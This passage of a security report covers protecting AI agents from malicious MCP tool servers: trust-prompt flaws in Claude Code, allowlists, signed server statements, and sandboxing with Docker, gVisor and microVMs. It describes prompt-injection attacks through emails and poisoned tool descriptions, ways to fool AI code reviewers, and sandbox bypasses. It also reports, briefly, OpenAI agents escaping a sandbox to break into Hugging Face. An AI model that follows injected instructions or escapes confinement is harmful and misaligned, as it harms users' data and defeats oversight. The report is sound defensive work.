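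OX asked Anthropic to make the kits run only commands on an allowlist, or only servers declared in advance in a manifest. Anthropic declined, saying the behaviour was expected. In a statement quoted by ITPro, the company said it did not consider the finding a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local-server adapters, but left developers responsible for securing their code.

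Anthropic has a reasonable technical case. A local server is a program that something has to start, and if the computer's owner chooses the command, running it gives nobody new access. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance likewise states that the local connection method "itself is not inherently vulnerable". Smimite, who audited his own team's MCP server in response to OX's advisory, also interprets the finding more narrowly than its headline suggests. He attributes the flaw to some applications accepting launch parameters from untrusted sources.

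But the argument that the user gave permission does not apply to GPT Researcher, where a visitor to a web page could enter a command that ran on someone else's machine. The visitor's consent does not protect the machine's owner, who was never asked. The argument applies better to desktop applications, though not to all of them. OX lists Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI among the vulnerable code editors and coding agents, but found only one, Windsurf, in which an attack needed no action from the user.

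OX's remedies would not have solved the whole problem either. Its own list includes Upsonic, an agent framework that already had an allowlist of commands. Attackers could bypass it through the arguments to `npx` and `npm`, which download and run packages and so can run almost any code. A manifest's trustworthiness depends on the people who approve its entries, and OX got a malicious test entry into nine of the eleven registries it tried. Still, kits that refused unknown commands by default would have protected developers who never thought about restricting them, and OX is right that many developers hadn't.

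### When the trust question comes too late

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the prompt "Do you trust this folder?" when a user opens a project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks that ran code before the user had agreed to anything.

In the simplest case, a developer copies a repository to their computer to review a proposed change. The repository contains a settings file with an attacker's hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set moment. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether to trust the project, so the hook ran before the developer could answer "no".

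*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a Check Point Research report, describes attacks of this kind through hooks, MCP server settings and environment variables, which are named values that a program reads when it starts. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* rates the flaws in hooks and MCP settings 8.7 out of 10 for severity. The environment variable flaw, which scored 5.3, let a project redirect Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server. Those requests contained the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer, and Claude Code could send them before it showed the warning.

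These flaws weaken Anthropic's reply to OX. A user's permission protects them only if the application asks for it before acting on the file. Anthropic's own developers got this order wrong in several places, so smaller teams will probably get it wrong too.

But they only partly support OX's diagnosis. A hook is a feature of Claude Code, so a kit that refused to launch unknown MCP servers would not have affected it. The redirected requests didn't involve launching a server. Stricter kits could have helped only with the attack through MCP settings.

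Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the trust question before it parses or runs any configuration from the project. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. Users of an application that follows this advice can still approve a bad command, but the application no longer runs one without their approval.

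### Pinned versions, hashes and signatures

Pinning controls which code an approved command loads. The weakest pin is a version number, because it relies on the registry to always supply the same files for that number. A hash is stronger, because any change to the file produces a different value. The operator records the hash of the reviewed package, and the installer recalculates it and stops if the two differ. The operator also needs a lock file, which records the version and hash of every dependency.

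A signature adds information about origin. The publisher signs the package with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. This protects against an attacker who replaces a download on its way to the user or breaks into the site that stores it, but not against a malicious publisher. The developer of the unofficial Postmark server could have signed the version that copied users' mail, and the signature would have been valid.

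The user of a remote server has no file to hash. Red Hat recommends that cloud-hosted servers let applications verify them cryptographically. This check can confirm the server's identity, but the operator can change the code and still pass it.

Pinning keeps a server at the version the reviewer approved, which blocks harmful updates but also leaves in place any flaw the developer has since repaired. The operator therefore needs a routine for noticing updates, reviewing them and moving the pin.

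### Nightly updates in the Docker MCP Catalog

Docker (2025), which makes a widely used system for packaging software in containers, described such a routine for its MCP Catalog. Docker builds many of the catalogue's local servers itself from the developers' public code. Each entry now contains the hash of one Git commit (a saved state of the source code), and Docker builds only from that commit. An automatic check rejects any entry without a valid commit hash.

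Docker chose commit hashes because the usual alternatives can later point to different code. A reference to `latest` or to a branch resolves to whatever code is there at build time. Someone can also delete a Git tag, which developers use to mark a release, and recreate it on different code. A commit hash depends on the content, so an audit tied to a hash always refers to the code the auditor read.

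Every night, a program checks the developers' repositories for newer commits. It opens a separate pull request for each server that has them. A pull request is a proposed change that others can inspect before it takes effect, and it shows exactly what code the update would bring in. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then examine the changes and write a report with a risk level. A critical finding blocks the update, high and medium findings produce a warning, and lower ones pass. In Docker's published example, the agents reviewed 23 commits to a server for the payments company Stripe and rated the risk as medium.

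This kind of review suits the Postmark attack, in which the harmful change was a single line that added a hidden recipient. Such a line is hard to spot in a whole program but much easier to spot in a list of changes since the last review. Several small updates that each look harmless could still add up to something harmful, and Docker also intends to review the complete code regularly.

An attacker can target the reviewing agents by hiding a prompt injection in a comment in the code they read. Docker therefore runs the agents in isolated containers. Each agent can read a temporary copy of the code but not alter it, and has no direct internet access. It never holds the keys to the AI service, because a separate proxy adds them to its requests. When the agent finishes, the surrounding program keeps two files with fixed names, the report and a list of labels, and deletes everything else.

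The isolation stops a hijacked agent from stealing secrets or tampering with the code, but the agent can still write a report that calls a dangerous update harmless. At the time of the announcement, Docker's staff were reading the reports, which gave them a chance to notice a false one. The company hoped eventually to approve most updates automatically, which would remove the human check in the cases where an attacker had fooled the agents.

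Docker, reporting on its own product, said it found logic errors with security consequences but nothing malicious. It did not publish how many updates the agents reviewed or how they performed on code with known backdoors, so the agents' recall is unknown.

Docker signs its container images and provides a command that verifies the signature and prints the hash of the commit the image came from. A user who always starts the image labelled `latest` will still receive new builds as Docker publishes them, so anyone who wants to keep the build they reviewed also has to pin the image's hash.

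### A signed document for each server

Pins and hashes are of little use for a remote server, so the application needs another way to decide whether to connect. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere proposes that each server publish a signed statement about itself, which the application checks before calling any tool. The scheme does not change MCP's messages, and applications that do not support it ignore the statement, so they can still use servers with or without one.

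The statement, which Metere calls a clearance assertion, is a short file at a fixed web address on the server. It contains the server's identity, publisher and version, a declaration that the server is an MCP server, a clearance level, the name of a signing key, and the signature. It may also list the web addresses where it is valid. The publisher creates the signature offline, so the private key never has to be on the server.

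The clearance level indicates the most sensitive data that the server may receive. Metere's default scale has six levels, starting with public, internal, confidential and restricted. A server cleared for confidential data may receive internal data but not restricted data. Hospitals, banks and governments can use their own scales instead.

The operator of the agent application keeps a list of trusted public keys and records the levels that each key may vouch for. In the strict version of Enclawed's software, the application locks this list at startup so that nothing can add a key while it runs. The application then makes the following checks in order and refuses the connection at the first failure:

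1. It can fetch the document and read it.
2. The document declares that the server is an MCP server.
3. The document names a signing key and carries a signature.
4. The key is on the operator's list.
5. The key has not expired.
6. The operator allows this key to vouch for the level claimed.
7. The signature matches the document's contents.
8. The level is at least as high as the data requires.
9. If the document lists permitted addresses, the server's address is among them.

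The sixth check stops a publisher from clearing its own server for more sensitive data than its key allows. For example, a key authorized only for internal data cannot be used to clear a server for restricted data, even if the signature is valid. An attacker also cannot raise the level in a genuine document, because the signature covers the level and would no longer match. The ninth check stops someone from reusing a genuine document at a different site, but only if the document includes the optional list of addresses.

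After a failure, the strict version refuses the connection, while the open version returns a warning and lets the application continue if it explicitly opts in.

Either way, the application records the decision in a log that links each entry to the one before it by a hash, so an auditor can detect a deleted or backdated entry. Each entry records an allowed connection, a refused connection, a connection that produced a warning, or a refused tool. The entry for an allowed connection gives the clearance level and the signing key but no tool name, so an investigator would need another record to find out which permitted tools the agent used.

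### The tool allowlist and the Gmail case

Under this scheme, an admitted server's tools can be called only if they are on an allowlist that the operator writes for that server. The application checks every call against the list and blocks an unlisted tool even if the server advertises it and the model requests it. An address without an entry in the operator's register cannot receive any calls. The application also repeats the clearance check on each call, so a server that passed once can still be refused later.

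For the Gmail server that prompted Metere's scheme, the operator's entry sets the level to internal and permits tools for reading and composing, including `list_labels`, `search_threads` and `create_draft`. Suppose the agent reads an email with hidden instructions to delete the whole mailbox, and the model proposes calling a tool named `delete_everything`. The application checks the allowlist in the Gmail entry and doesn't find that name, so it logs the refusal and returns an error to the agent. It sends nothing to Google, so the call is blocked even if Google's server has such a tool.

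The same rule covers one kind of later change, the addition of new tools. If Google added a deletion tool, the application would refuse it until the operator put it on the list.

The hidden instructions could still do some harm with the tools on the list. The model might search for private messages and copy them into a draft addressed to the attacker. Because the operator allowed drafting but not sending, the draft stays in the mailbox unless the user sends it.

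The Gmail case provides little evidence about the signed document, because Google doesn't publish one. Enclawed instead uses its own signed connector, which comes with the allowlist and skips the clearance check. Public MCP servers generally don't publish such documents, so the allowlist, which needs no cooperation from the server, is the part most operators can use now.

### How far the evaluation goes

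The scheme and its Google connector passed all 48 tests that Metere ran. In one group, the application refused all 31 disguised tool names, such as a permitted name followed by a semicolon and a forbidden one, without any network traffic. In another, it accepted two valid clearance documents and rejected twelve invalid ones, each at the expected check. Most of the testing used simulated servers, but in a live test against Gmail the application passed a permitted call on to Google and blocked a forbidden one.

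Metere also used a small language model, Llama 3.2, to generate attacks consisting of 27,025 different tool names and 14,378 different forged documents. The application rejected all of them.

The size of these totals adds little evidence of security. The application accepts a tool name only if it exactly matches an entry on the list, so the millionth variation tests the same comparison as the first. The language model also had no trusted private key, so it could not have produced a valid signature without breaking the cryptography. The bulk tests are useful mainly for catching programming mistakes. The attack tests exposed one in an earlier version, which accepted a valid document from the wrong address, and Metere then added the address check.

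Metere tested his own product, but the narrow scope of his tests is a bigger limitation. The results show that the application enforces its rules, but not whether operators write good allowlists, how often the rules interfere with legitimate work, or how much harm they prevent in practice.

Metere acknowledges several gaps in the design. An admitted server can misuse its permitted tools, as the Postmark server did with a tool for sending mail, and the scheme does not inspect the data that passes through a permitted call. The design also lacked revocation when he published the paper in June 2026, so there was no channel for telling applications to stop trusting a publisher's stolen signing key. The key would keep working until its expiry date, if it had one, or until each operator heard of the theft and removed it from their own list.

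The signed document also contains no hash of the server's code or tool descriptions, so both can change while the document still confirms the server's identity and clearance. Metere leaves that problem to a separate monitoring layer.

### Comparing tool descriptions with the approved copy

A fairly simple check can detect later changes to a server's tools. When the operator admits the server, the application saves the name, text and schema of every approved tool. Each time it receives a tool list, it compares its entries with the saved ones before any of the text reaches the model. If an entry differs, the application withholds that tool and alerts the operator.

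In an invented example, a weather server's `get_weather` tool takes one argument, the location. A month later, the server returns the same tool with a second argument, `context`, and instructions for the model to fill it with a summary of the conversation. An allowlist of tool names would still allow the tool because its name hasn't changed, but comparing its full entry with the original would catch the change.

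The application should put the fields of each entry in a fixed order before calculating a hash, so that a harmless reordering doesn't trigger an alert. It should store the full text as well as the hash, because the hash shows only that something changed, and a reviewer needs to see what. It should also file each entry under a reliable identity for the server, not the name the server gives itself, since Model Context Protocol warns that two servers may use the same name. Metere suggests combining the identity in the signed document with the tool's name. An operator without signed documents can use the server's web address or its pinned package.

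Metere would have the monitor save each tool's entry the first time it encounters the tool after admission. If the server changed its descriptions between the review and that moment, the monitor would use the altered text as its baseline. Saving the copy that the reviewer read is safer.

The comparison should also cover a tool's annotations, which are labels describing its behaviour, such as "read-only". Under the protocol, applications should not trust annotations from untrusted servers, so a label is weak evidence of what the tool does. But if a tool loses its read-only label after approval, the operator has good reason to review it again.

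Metere argues against relying on the model to spot suspicious changes. A comparison of two texts gives the same answer every time, and it finishes before the new text can influence the model. Metere also cites tests in which models with permissive instructions missed changed schemas completely. These tests are not independent evidence, because they came from AlgoVoi, a company that contributed to his paper, but the argument does not depend on them.

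Comparing tool descriptions cannot reveal a change in a server's behaviour. A remote weather server could start recording the locations that people ask about, or returning results that contain instructions, without changing a word of its tool list.

### Reviewing again after a change

After a change, the operator needs to repeat only the parts of the review that the change puts in doubt. The table lists these parts for common changes.

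| Change | How the operator finds out | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a local server | A newer release or commit than the pinned one | The changed code and dependencies, then a trial run |
| Different launch command | The stored command no longer matches | The full command, before it runs |
| Rewritten description or new argument | The saved copy no longer matches | The new text, alongside the other servers' tools |
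| Additional tool | The name is not on the allowlist | The tool's purpose and privileges |
| New code on a remote server | Often no visible sign | Behaviour, by repeating the trial on fake data |

While a review is pending, a pinned local server can keep running its old version, unless the update fixes a serious flaw. This is not possible with a remote server, because the old version may no longer exist. Instead, the application can withhold the changed tool and leave the others available. It could also keep giving the model the approved description, which keeps the new text out of the model's context. But if the tool's arguments have changed, calls will fail, and the error messages will add new text from the server to the context.

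Developers often fix typos and reword descriptions, so most alerts will be harmless. A tired operator may start approving changes without reading them, as with a scanner's false alarms. Showing only the changed words makes each decision quicker, and removing unused tools from the allowlist reduces the number of decisions.

The case in the last row of the table requires scheduled checks rather than an alert. Anthropic continues to review the connectors in its own directory. An organisation that depends on a remote tool from elsewhere can repeat its trial at set intervals and compare the results with those from the original review. If it does this every three months, a harmful change could go unnoticed for nearly that long, so servers that handle sensitive data need shorter intervals.

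## Isolating a server from the machine it runs on

A sandbox limits the damage when a review missed a flaw or an update made a library harmful. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the server's code.

A hypothetical local server converts Word documents to PDF. It needs access to one folder, where it reads the originals and saves the results, and it needs no network access.

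### What an unconfined server inherits

Like any local server, the converter runs with the user's rights unless someone restricts it. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025), a study of access control for tool servers, reports that many MCP servers run with no such restriction.

The converter can read the user's files, change or delete most of them, and write to files that other programs run later. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives the example of `~/.zshrc`, a list of commands that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. A command added there keeps running after the user uninstalls the server.

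The converter also receives a copy of the application's environment variables, unless the application filters them. Developers often keep passwords and API keys in these variables, so a malicious server may find secrets without searching the disk. It can also list the user's other programs, stop them and start new ones. It can contact any network address the machine can reach, including office systems closed to the internet.

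Most servers need some of this access. Bühler and colleagues had language models read the code of 296 popular MCP servers and list what each one required. About 83% needed outgoing network access, 80% read environment variables, 74% read files and 49% wrote files. But a server that needs only one environment variable still receives all of them from the operating system.

The operating system can enforce these limits because its rules also cover any program that the server starts. The agent application can check a call before sending it, but as NVIDIA points out, it cannot see or control what a subprocess does afterwards.

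### Starting the converter in a sandbox

With Docker, the operator can set all the limits in the launch command, so they apply before any of the server's code runs:

```
docker run -i --rm --user 1000 --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/ana/convert,dst=/work \
  --cap-drop ALL --network none \
  --memory 512m --cpus 1 --pids-limit 64 \
  converter@sha256:...
```

The last line names the reviewed image by its hash, shortened here. The other options carry out the steps below.

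Docker passes none of the user's environment variables to a container unless the command names them. This meets Errico and colleagues' rule that a server's container must not inherit credentials or variables from the host machine. Claude Code's built-in sandbox for shell commands is less strict. It passes on every variable by default, including any credentials, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. A separate setting removes credentials for Anthropic and cloud providers.

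Next, the operator decides which folders the server can access. The `--mount` option makes one folder visible inside the container, `--read-only` prevents changes to the container's own files, and `--tmpfs` provides scratch space that disappears when the server stops. The converter cannot access the user's other files. By contrast, Claude Code's shell sandbox by default allows writing only in the working folder but reading almost anywhere, including the folder that holds the user's login keys, so users have to block such folders themselves.

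Some sandboxes check file paths instead of hiding files. Anthropic warns that the software must follow any symbolic link, a file that points to another location, before it checks the path. Otherwise a link inside the permitted folder can lead to a file outside it.

The third step limits system calls, which are requests a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to do things like open a file or start another program. On Linux, seccomp can block chosen calls, and Docker applies a seccomp filter by default. The `--cap-drop ALL` option removes special administrative powers, and `--user` runs the converter as an ordinary user. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the Kubernetes container system, combines the same restrictions with a separate kernel. The design also discards each sandbox after one session so that nothing one user leaves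 behind can affect the next.

The converter gets no network access. A server that needs it should get a single route, through a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this arrangement in the company's sandbox runtime, an open-source program that can confine MCP servers. The confined process can reach only a local socket that leads to the proxy, which checks the requested domain.

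AgentBox, the sandbox that Bühler and colleagues built, downloads the server's package inside the container before closing the network, so a malicious installer could send out the contents of any folder already mounted. The Docker command above avoids this if the operator builds the image beforehand, with no user folder attached.

The Docker command limits memory, processor time and the number of processes so that a faulty conversion can't freeze the computer. The kernel enforces all three limits. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) present a lightweight Linux sandbox that needs no administrator rights and counts memory requests in a supervising process instead of using kernel limits. They consider this sufficient for buggy code but recommend kernel limits against a deliberate attack. The Docker command doesn't limit the size of the mounted folder, so the converter could still fill the disk.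 Errico and colleagues ask for a disk quota as well.

The `-i` flag keeps standard input open so the agent application can send requests and read the replies. An operator can undo much of the container's isolation by giving it another channel to the host. Anthropic warns, for example, that access to Docker's control socket effectively gives a process access to the host machine.

If the sandbox cannot start, the server should not run either. If Docker is missing, the launch command fails and the converter stays off. By default, Claude Code's shell sandbox instead displays a warning and runs commands unconfined when a required component is missing. Administrators can change this with the `failIfUnavailable` setting.

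### What the converter can still do

| | Without the sandbox | With the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Every file the user can open, and any variables the application passes on | The conversion folder and the program's own files |
| Change | Most of the user's files, including startup scripts | The conversion folder and temporary files |
| Send | Anything it has read, to any address the machine can reach | Replies to the agent application |

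A malicious converter can still delete the originals in the folder, encrypt them for ransom, or change a figure in a contract during conversion.

The converter can also leak information without network access. It could return the text of a confidential document from the same folder, along with an instruction to mail it to an attacker. If the model follows the instruction and has a mail tool, the document leaves through a different server, even though the converter's sandbox has worked as designed. The folder should therefore contain only the documents for the current job.

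The operator can also split the folder, mounting the originals as read-only and letting the converter write to a second, empty folder. This protects the originals but not the results. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, offers a mode that allows writing but not deletion. This protects less, because a program that can overwrite a document can still destroy its contents. Sandlock can hold all changes in a separate layer until the application accepts or discards them. A person could review these changes and notice a missing file, but probably not an altered figure on page 30 of a document.

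The folder should not be a software project either. Projects often contain files that control the agent application, such as `.mcp.json`, which lists servers and their launch commands. A converter that can edit this file could add a command for the application to run outside the sandbox. For this reason, NVIDIA wants sandboxes to block agents from changing any configuration file, even with the user's approval. Anthropic's runtime blocks writes to `.mcp.json` and to Git's hooks at the top of a project. On Linux, the runtime makes its list of blocked files at launch, so it does not protect a repository created later in the session.

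### Testing the boundary

GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in versions of Anthropic's runtime before 0.0.16. If the user allowed no domains, as in the converter's "no network" rule, the runtime did not properly enforce the network restriction, so the strictest setting could give the least protection. An operator who read only the configuration would have believed the converter was offline.

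A short test from inside the sandbox would have exposed the bug. Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock with ten checks, most of which paired an action that the rules allow with a similar one that they forbid. For the converter, the operator could try to open a file in the folder, then one outside it, and then try to contact a website. The permitted actions are needed because a broken server would fail every forbidden action even if the sandbox didn't work.

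The sandbox should enforce the limits on what a server can access, because the server's own rules are no protection if the server is malicious. In an example from the documentation of gradion-ai, which publishes software for running an agent's code, a file server would have allowed access to `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, but the sandbox around it blocked the read with an "operation not permitted" error.

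Bühler and colleagues tested AgentBox on a server they had written to steal a private login key. When the server ran directly on the machine, it read the key and sent it out. When they blocked its network access, it could read the key but not send it out, though it could still have returned the key to the model in a result. When they also blocked access to the folder containing the key, the server could not read it.

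They also ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that AgentBox can stop the attacks in eight, cannot stop those in five, and can stop some of those in the last, which combines several. It blocked a maps server that secretly swapped Google's address for the attacker's. It did not stop a clock server whose tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through another server. It also let through an attack on a database that the server was allowed to use.

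Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBox prevents every attack that targets system resources and goes beyond the server's permissions. This is close to true by definition, because a sandbox blocks such access. Eight out of 14 is therefore not a general success rate, and it would have been lower if the collections had contained more poisoned descriptions.

### What enforces the boundary

An attacker can escape from a sandbox through a flaw in the software that enforces it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) divides sandboxes into those that share the host's kernel, those that rely on a language runtime such as WebAssembly, and those that give the program its own kernel. A runtime can confine only programs written or compiled for it, so for existing servers the choice is mostly between sharing the host's kernel and having a separate one.

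Seatbelt, part of macOS, confines an ordinary process by applying a policy to it, and bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, does so by giving the process a private view of the file system and the network. Containers use much the same Linux features as bubblewrap and add a packaged set of files. With all three, the server makes system calls to the kernel that runs the whole machine, so a serious flaw in that kernel can give an attacker everything on the machine. Containers on a Mac are a partial exception, because Docker Desktop and similar products run them inside a Linux virtual machine. A flaw in the virtual machine's kernel exposes the virtual machine and the folders it shares with macOS, but not macOS directly.

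gVisor, developed by Google, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one. As *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains, a component called Sentry answers most system calls itself, and another, Gofer, handles files. The server can therefore reach far less of the real kernel, and many flaws in it are out of range. But Sentry still runs on the real kernel, so *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of a virtual machine. gVisor also lacks some system calls and supports fewer programs than Docker does. An operator should try the converter on real documents before choosing it.

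A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break through the virtual machine monitor, the program that separates the guest from the host machine. Small virtual machines, or microVMs, leave out most of the simulated hardware so that there is less code to attack. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a sandbox design for agents, uses the Firecracker monitor for this reason and because it lets the host choose exactly which channels the guest gets. Kata Containers puts each container or group of containers in a light virtual machine. A full virtual machine runs a complete operating system and needs more memory and disk space.

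A separate kernel does not prevent every leak. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* studies leaks in both containers and virtual machines through the memory where a kernel keeps recently used files. It notes that gVisor does not necessarily make private copies of files on the host machine.

| Technology | What enforces the boundary | What a kernel flaw could expose | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
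| Seatbelt, bubblewrap | The host machine's kernel | The whole machine | About 30 ms to start (bubblewrap) |
| Container | The host machine's kernel and the container software | The whole machine; on a Mac, the Linux virtual machine | About 90 to 430 ms to start, under 1 ms per operation |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel running on the real one | The whole machine, but through fewer flaws | About 200 ms to start, file reads 20% to 40% slower |
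| MicroVM | The virtual machine monitor and the processor | The guest, unless the monitor also has a flaw | About 100 ms to a few hundred ms to start |
| Full virtual machine | The virtual machine monitor and the processor | The guest, unless the monitor also has a flaw | Up to 30 s to start and 4 GB of memory (a macOS guest) |

Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but does not rank Seatbelt against microVMs, because the answer depends on the attacks the operator expects. Sandlock shares the host machine's kernel. Wang and Zheng treat kernel flaws as outside its scope and recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

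Established isolation technologies may not be the weakest part of a sandbox. Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software held up across its products, but that the proxy it built itself failed. For a single user with a reviewed converter, a configuration mistake is probably a bigger risk than a kernel flaw, so denying the converter access to a folder it doesn't need does more good than moving it from a container to a microVM. That balance may shift as agents get better at finding flaws. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after exploiting a chain of vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox and reach the internet.

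### What isolation costs

The container figures in the table are the only ones measured on MCP servers. Bühler and colleagues timed five servers on a MacBook Pro and on a Linux virtual machine, with and without AgentBox. The sandbox added about 90 to 320 milliseconds to startup on the Mac and about 180 to 430 on Linux. Once a server was running, operations such as reading a file or fetching a web page took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 on Linux. The timings exclude downloading and installing the package, which a user would notice on first use.

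The other figures are rougher and come from different machines, so small differences between them mean little. Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times for bubblewrap, gVisor and Firecracker, but they benchmarked only Docker against their own product, Sandlock. Docker took about 44 times as long to run a trivial command, or roughly a quarter of a second against 6 milliseconds.

The delay matters more when the sandbox starts often. An agent may run dozens of shell commands a minute, and a quarter of a second on each adds up. A tool server normally starts only once per session, and starting the container usually takes less time than a single response from the model. Sandlock's speed would matter more for a server that confines each tool call separately, an arrangement that Wang and Zheng suggest. The converter could then open only the document named in the call.

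*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of agents in healthcare, reports the slower file access under gVisor. It calls the overhead acceptable because those agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. A converter does much more file reading, so the slowdown could be more noticeable there, especially with big documents. gVisor also added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, which would not affect an offline server.

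Running every server in its own full virtual machine takes a lot of memory and processing power. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on the macOS desktop, gives each virtual machine four processor cores and 4 GB of memory. Storing only the differences from a shared disk image cut the start-up time from about five minutes to under 30 seconds, and a computer with 64 GB of memory could run seven virtual machines at once. A virtual machine without a desktop would need less, but a user with ten small servers would still notice the load.

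The effort of setting up a sandbox may put people off more than the delay. In an online survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. Respondents commonly complained that sandboxes were hard to install and hard to share files with. Prasakis treats the result as an informal signal because only 68 of the 80 respondents used coding agents, and he recruited respondents through his own contacts, a start-up community and his university.

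Someone also has to work out which permissions each server needs. Bühler and colleagues tried to automate this with language models that read a server's code and list the permissions. They compared the models' lists for 48 servers with lists that two of the researchers had written by hand, and 28 matched exactly. There were 29 differences in total, and in 23 of them the models had left out a permission that the researchers had included. Unnecessary permissions are more dangerous than missing ones, because the user will notice when a missing permission makes a tool fail, but nothing appears to go wrong when a server has a permission it doesn't need.

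The study's headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from a different check, based on much less evidence. The researchers sent generated lists to the developers of 96 servers, and about three-quarters did not reply. The percentage appears to be based on 17 acceptances and four rejections. The generated list is a useful first draft, but it permits only a general kind of access, such as reading files, so a person still has to choose which folder the server can read.

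### When the sandbox leaves out the tool servers

A product's sandbox may not cover its tool servers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers commands that the agent runs through its Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools, and any programs those commands start. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, MCP servers and hooks are separate processes that "run unconstrained on the host". If a developer turns on the sandbox and then adds the converter, the sandbox therefore does not restrict the converter.

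The gap makes sense because the feature is meant to let the agent run shell commands with fewer approval prompts. But a user could easily assume from the name "sandbox" that it covers the whole session.

Anthropic suggests closing the gap by running all of Claude Code inside either Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a container, or a virtual machine. Every server is then inside the boundary, but they all share Claude Code's permissions. Claude Code has to contact Anthropic's servers and write to its own settings folder, so the converter could do both as well. It is stricter to wrap the converter separately with the runtime's `srt` command, which can start a single MCP server with its own rules. The runtime is still in beta, and its configuration format may change.

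Bühler and colleagues illustrate the advantage of separate boundaries with an agent that writes documentation. One server reads the source code and another fetches web pages. A poisoned description contains instructions for the model to erase each file after reading it and send the contents to an attacker's website. Both steps fail because the file server can only read the code and the web server can contact only the documentation site. A single sandbox around both would need to track which server made each request.

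Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent, including local MCP servers, in a virtual machine that could access only the folders the user had chosen. Anthropic then moved the local servers onto the host machine because they were harder to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to the virtual machine could break the software they depended on, and some had to work with other programs on the computer, such as a database. The company now treats a local server like any other software that a user installs, and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Code that the agent writes still runs in the virtual machine.

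Anthropic also moved the part of Cowork that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine, because the whole product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, since the code that the agent runs is still confined. This reasoning does not apply to a local server, whose own code now runs on the host machine with the user's privileges, so security depends on vetting the server instead of confining it.

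NVIDIA's security team recommends sandboxing the entire coding environment and everything it starts, including hooks and the scripts that launch MCP servers, and using a separate kernel where possible. It requires only limits on network access and blocks on writing to configuration files or outside the workspace. Errico and colleagues go further and say that every MCP server must run in a container or virtual machine.

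A single virtual machine suits some servers badly, for the reasons Anthropic gives, but those reasons do not justify leaving every server unconfined. The converter needs no database or other local program, so it has no compatibility problem. A server that needs a database can run in a container with one connection to that database. Separate containers also keep each server's software apart, so updating one need not break another. Errico and colleagues' rule is a sensible default, and an operator should have to give a reason for each exception. An exempt server still has the user's full access, so it needs closer vetting and, ideally, a separate user account with few files.

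### What security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint security software, which monitors the files, programs and network connections on employees' computers for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that the virtual machine isolating the agent also blocked this monitoring. The virtual machine appeared to the software as one large process, and the software could not detect what the agent was doing inside it.

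Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork after the fact, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Live monitoring might let a security team stop a server that has begun encrypting files, while a team relying on exported logs may only find out later how many files it has lost. A company whose rules require live monitoring might have to reject Cowork or install a monitoring program inside the virtual machine.

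How much visibility is lost depends on the technology. A server under Seatbelt or bubblewrap is still an ordinary process on the host, so existing security software can usually monitor it. The same is generally true of containers on Linux, but on a Mac, containers run inside a virtual machine and are hidden in the same way as Cowork's agent. gVisor is in between, because software on the host can monitor the substitute kernel's activity but not each request the server makes.

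Operators can recover some visibility at the boundary. *Tracekit Box* decides on every attempt to leave the microVM and signs a record of each decision, so an outsider can later check whether anyone has altered the log. The record would show that a server tried to contact an unknown address, but it would show much less about the converter, which works inside the folder and has no network access. However, the folder is on the host machine, so security software there can still detect when many documents change at once.

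## Limiting network access and credentials

The PDF converter can run offline, but many servers need outgoing network access. For example, a hypothetical local server reads log files from one folder and files bug reports on an online issue tracker at `api.tracker.example`, using the user's account. The operator has to let it reach the tracker without letting it send data anywhere else. The server also needs a credential, a secret such as a password or key that proves whose account it is using, and the operator wants that credential to be of little use to a thief.

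### Why file and network limits need each other

Suppose an attacker takes over the bug-report server through a compromised library. The table shows what the attacker can do with and without each limit.

| | Network limited to the tracker | Network open |
|---|---|---|
| Files limited to the log folder | Damage the logs, misuse the tracker account, post the logs on the tracker | Send the logs and the tracker credential to any address, download malware, probe other office systems |
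| All the user's files open | Read private keys, and plant commands that later run outside the sandbox with full network access | Read private keys and send them out at once |

Limiting a server's network access protects less than it seems to if file access is left unrestricted. The server cannot send a private key to the attacker directly, but it can add a command to one of the user's startup files, which run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns of this in its documentation for a Claude Code setting that turns off file limits but keeps network limits. Claude Code ignores the setting in a project's own files, so a downloaded project cannot use it to weaken the sandbox.

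Small exceptions can have the same effect. If the operator lets the server write to a folder that contains the user's programs, the attacker can replace one and wait for the user to run it. Anyone who loosens one limit should therefore check that the change does not undo the other.

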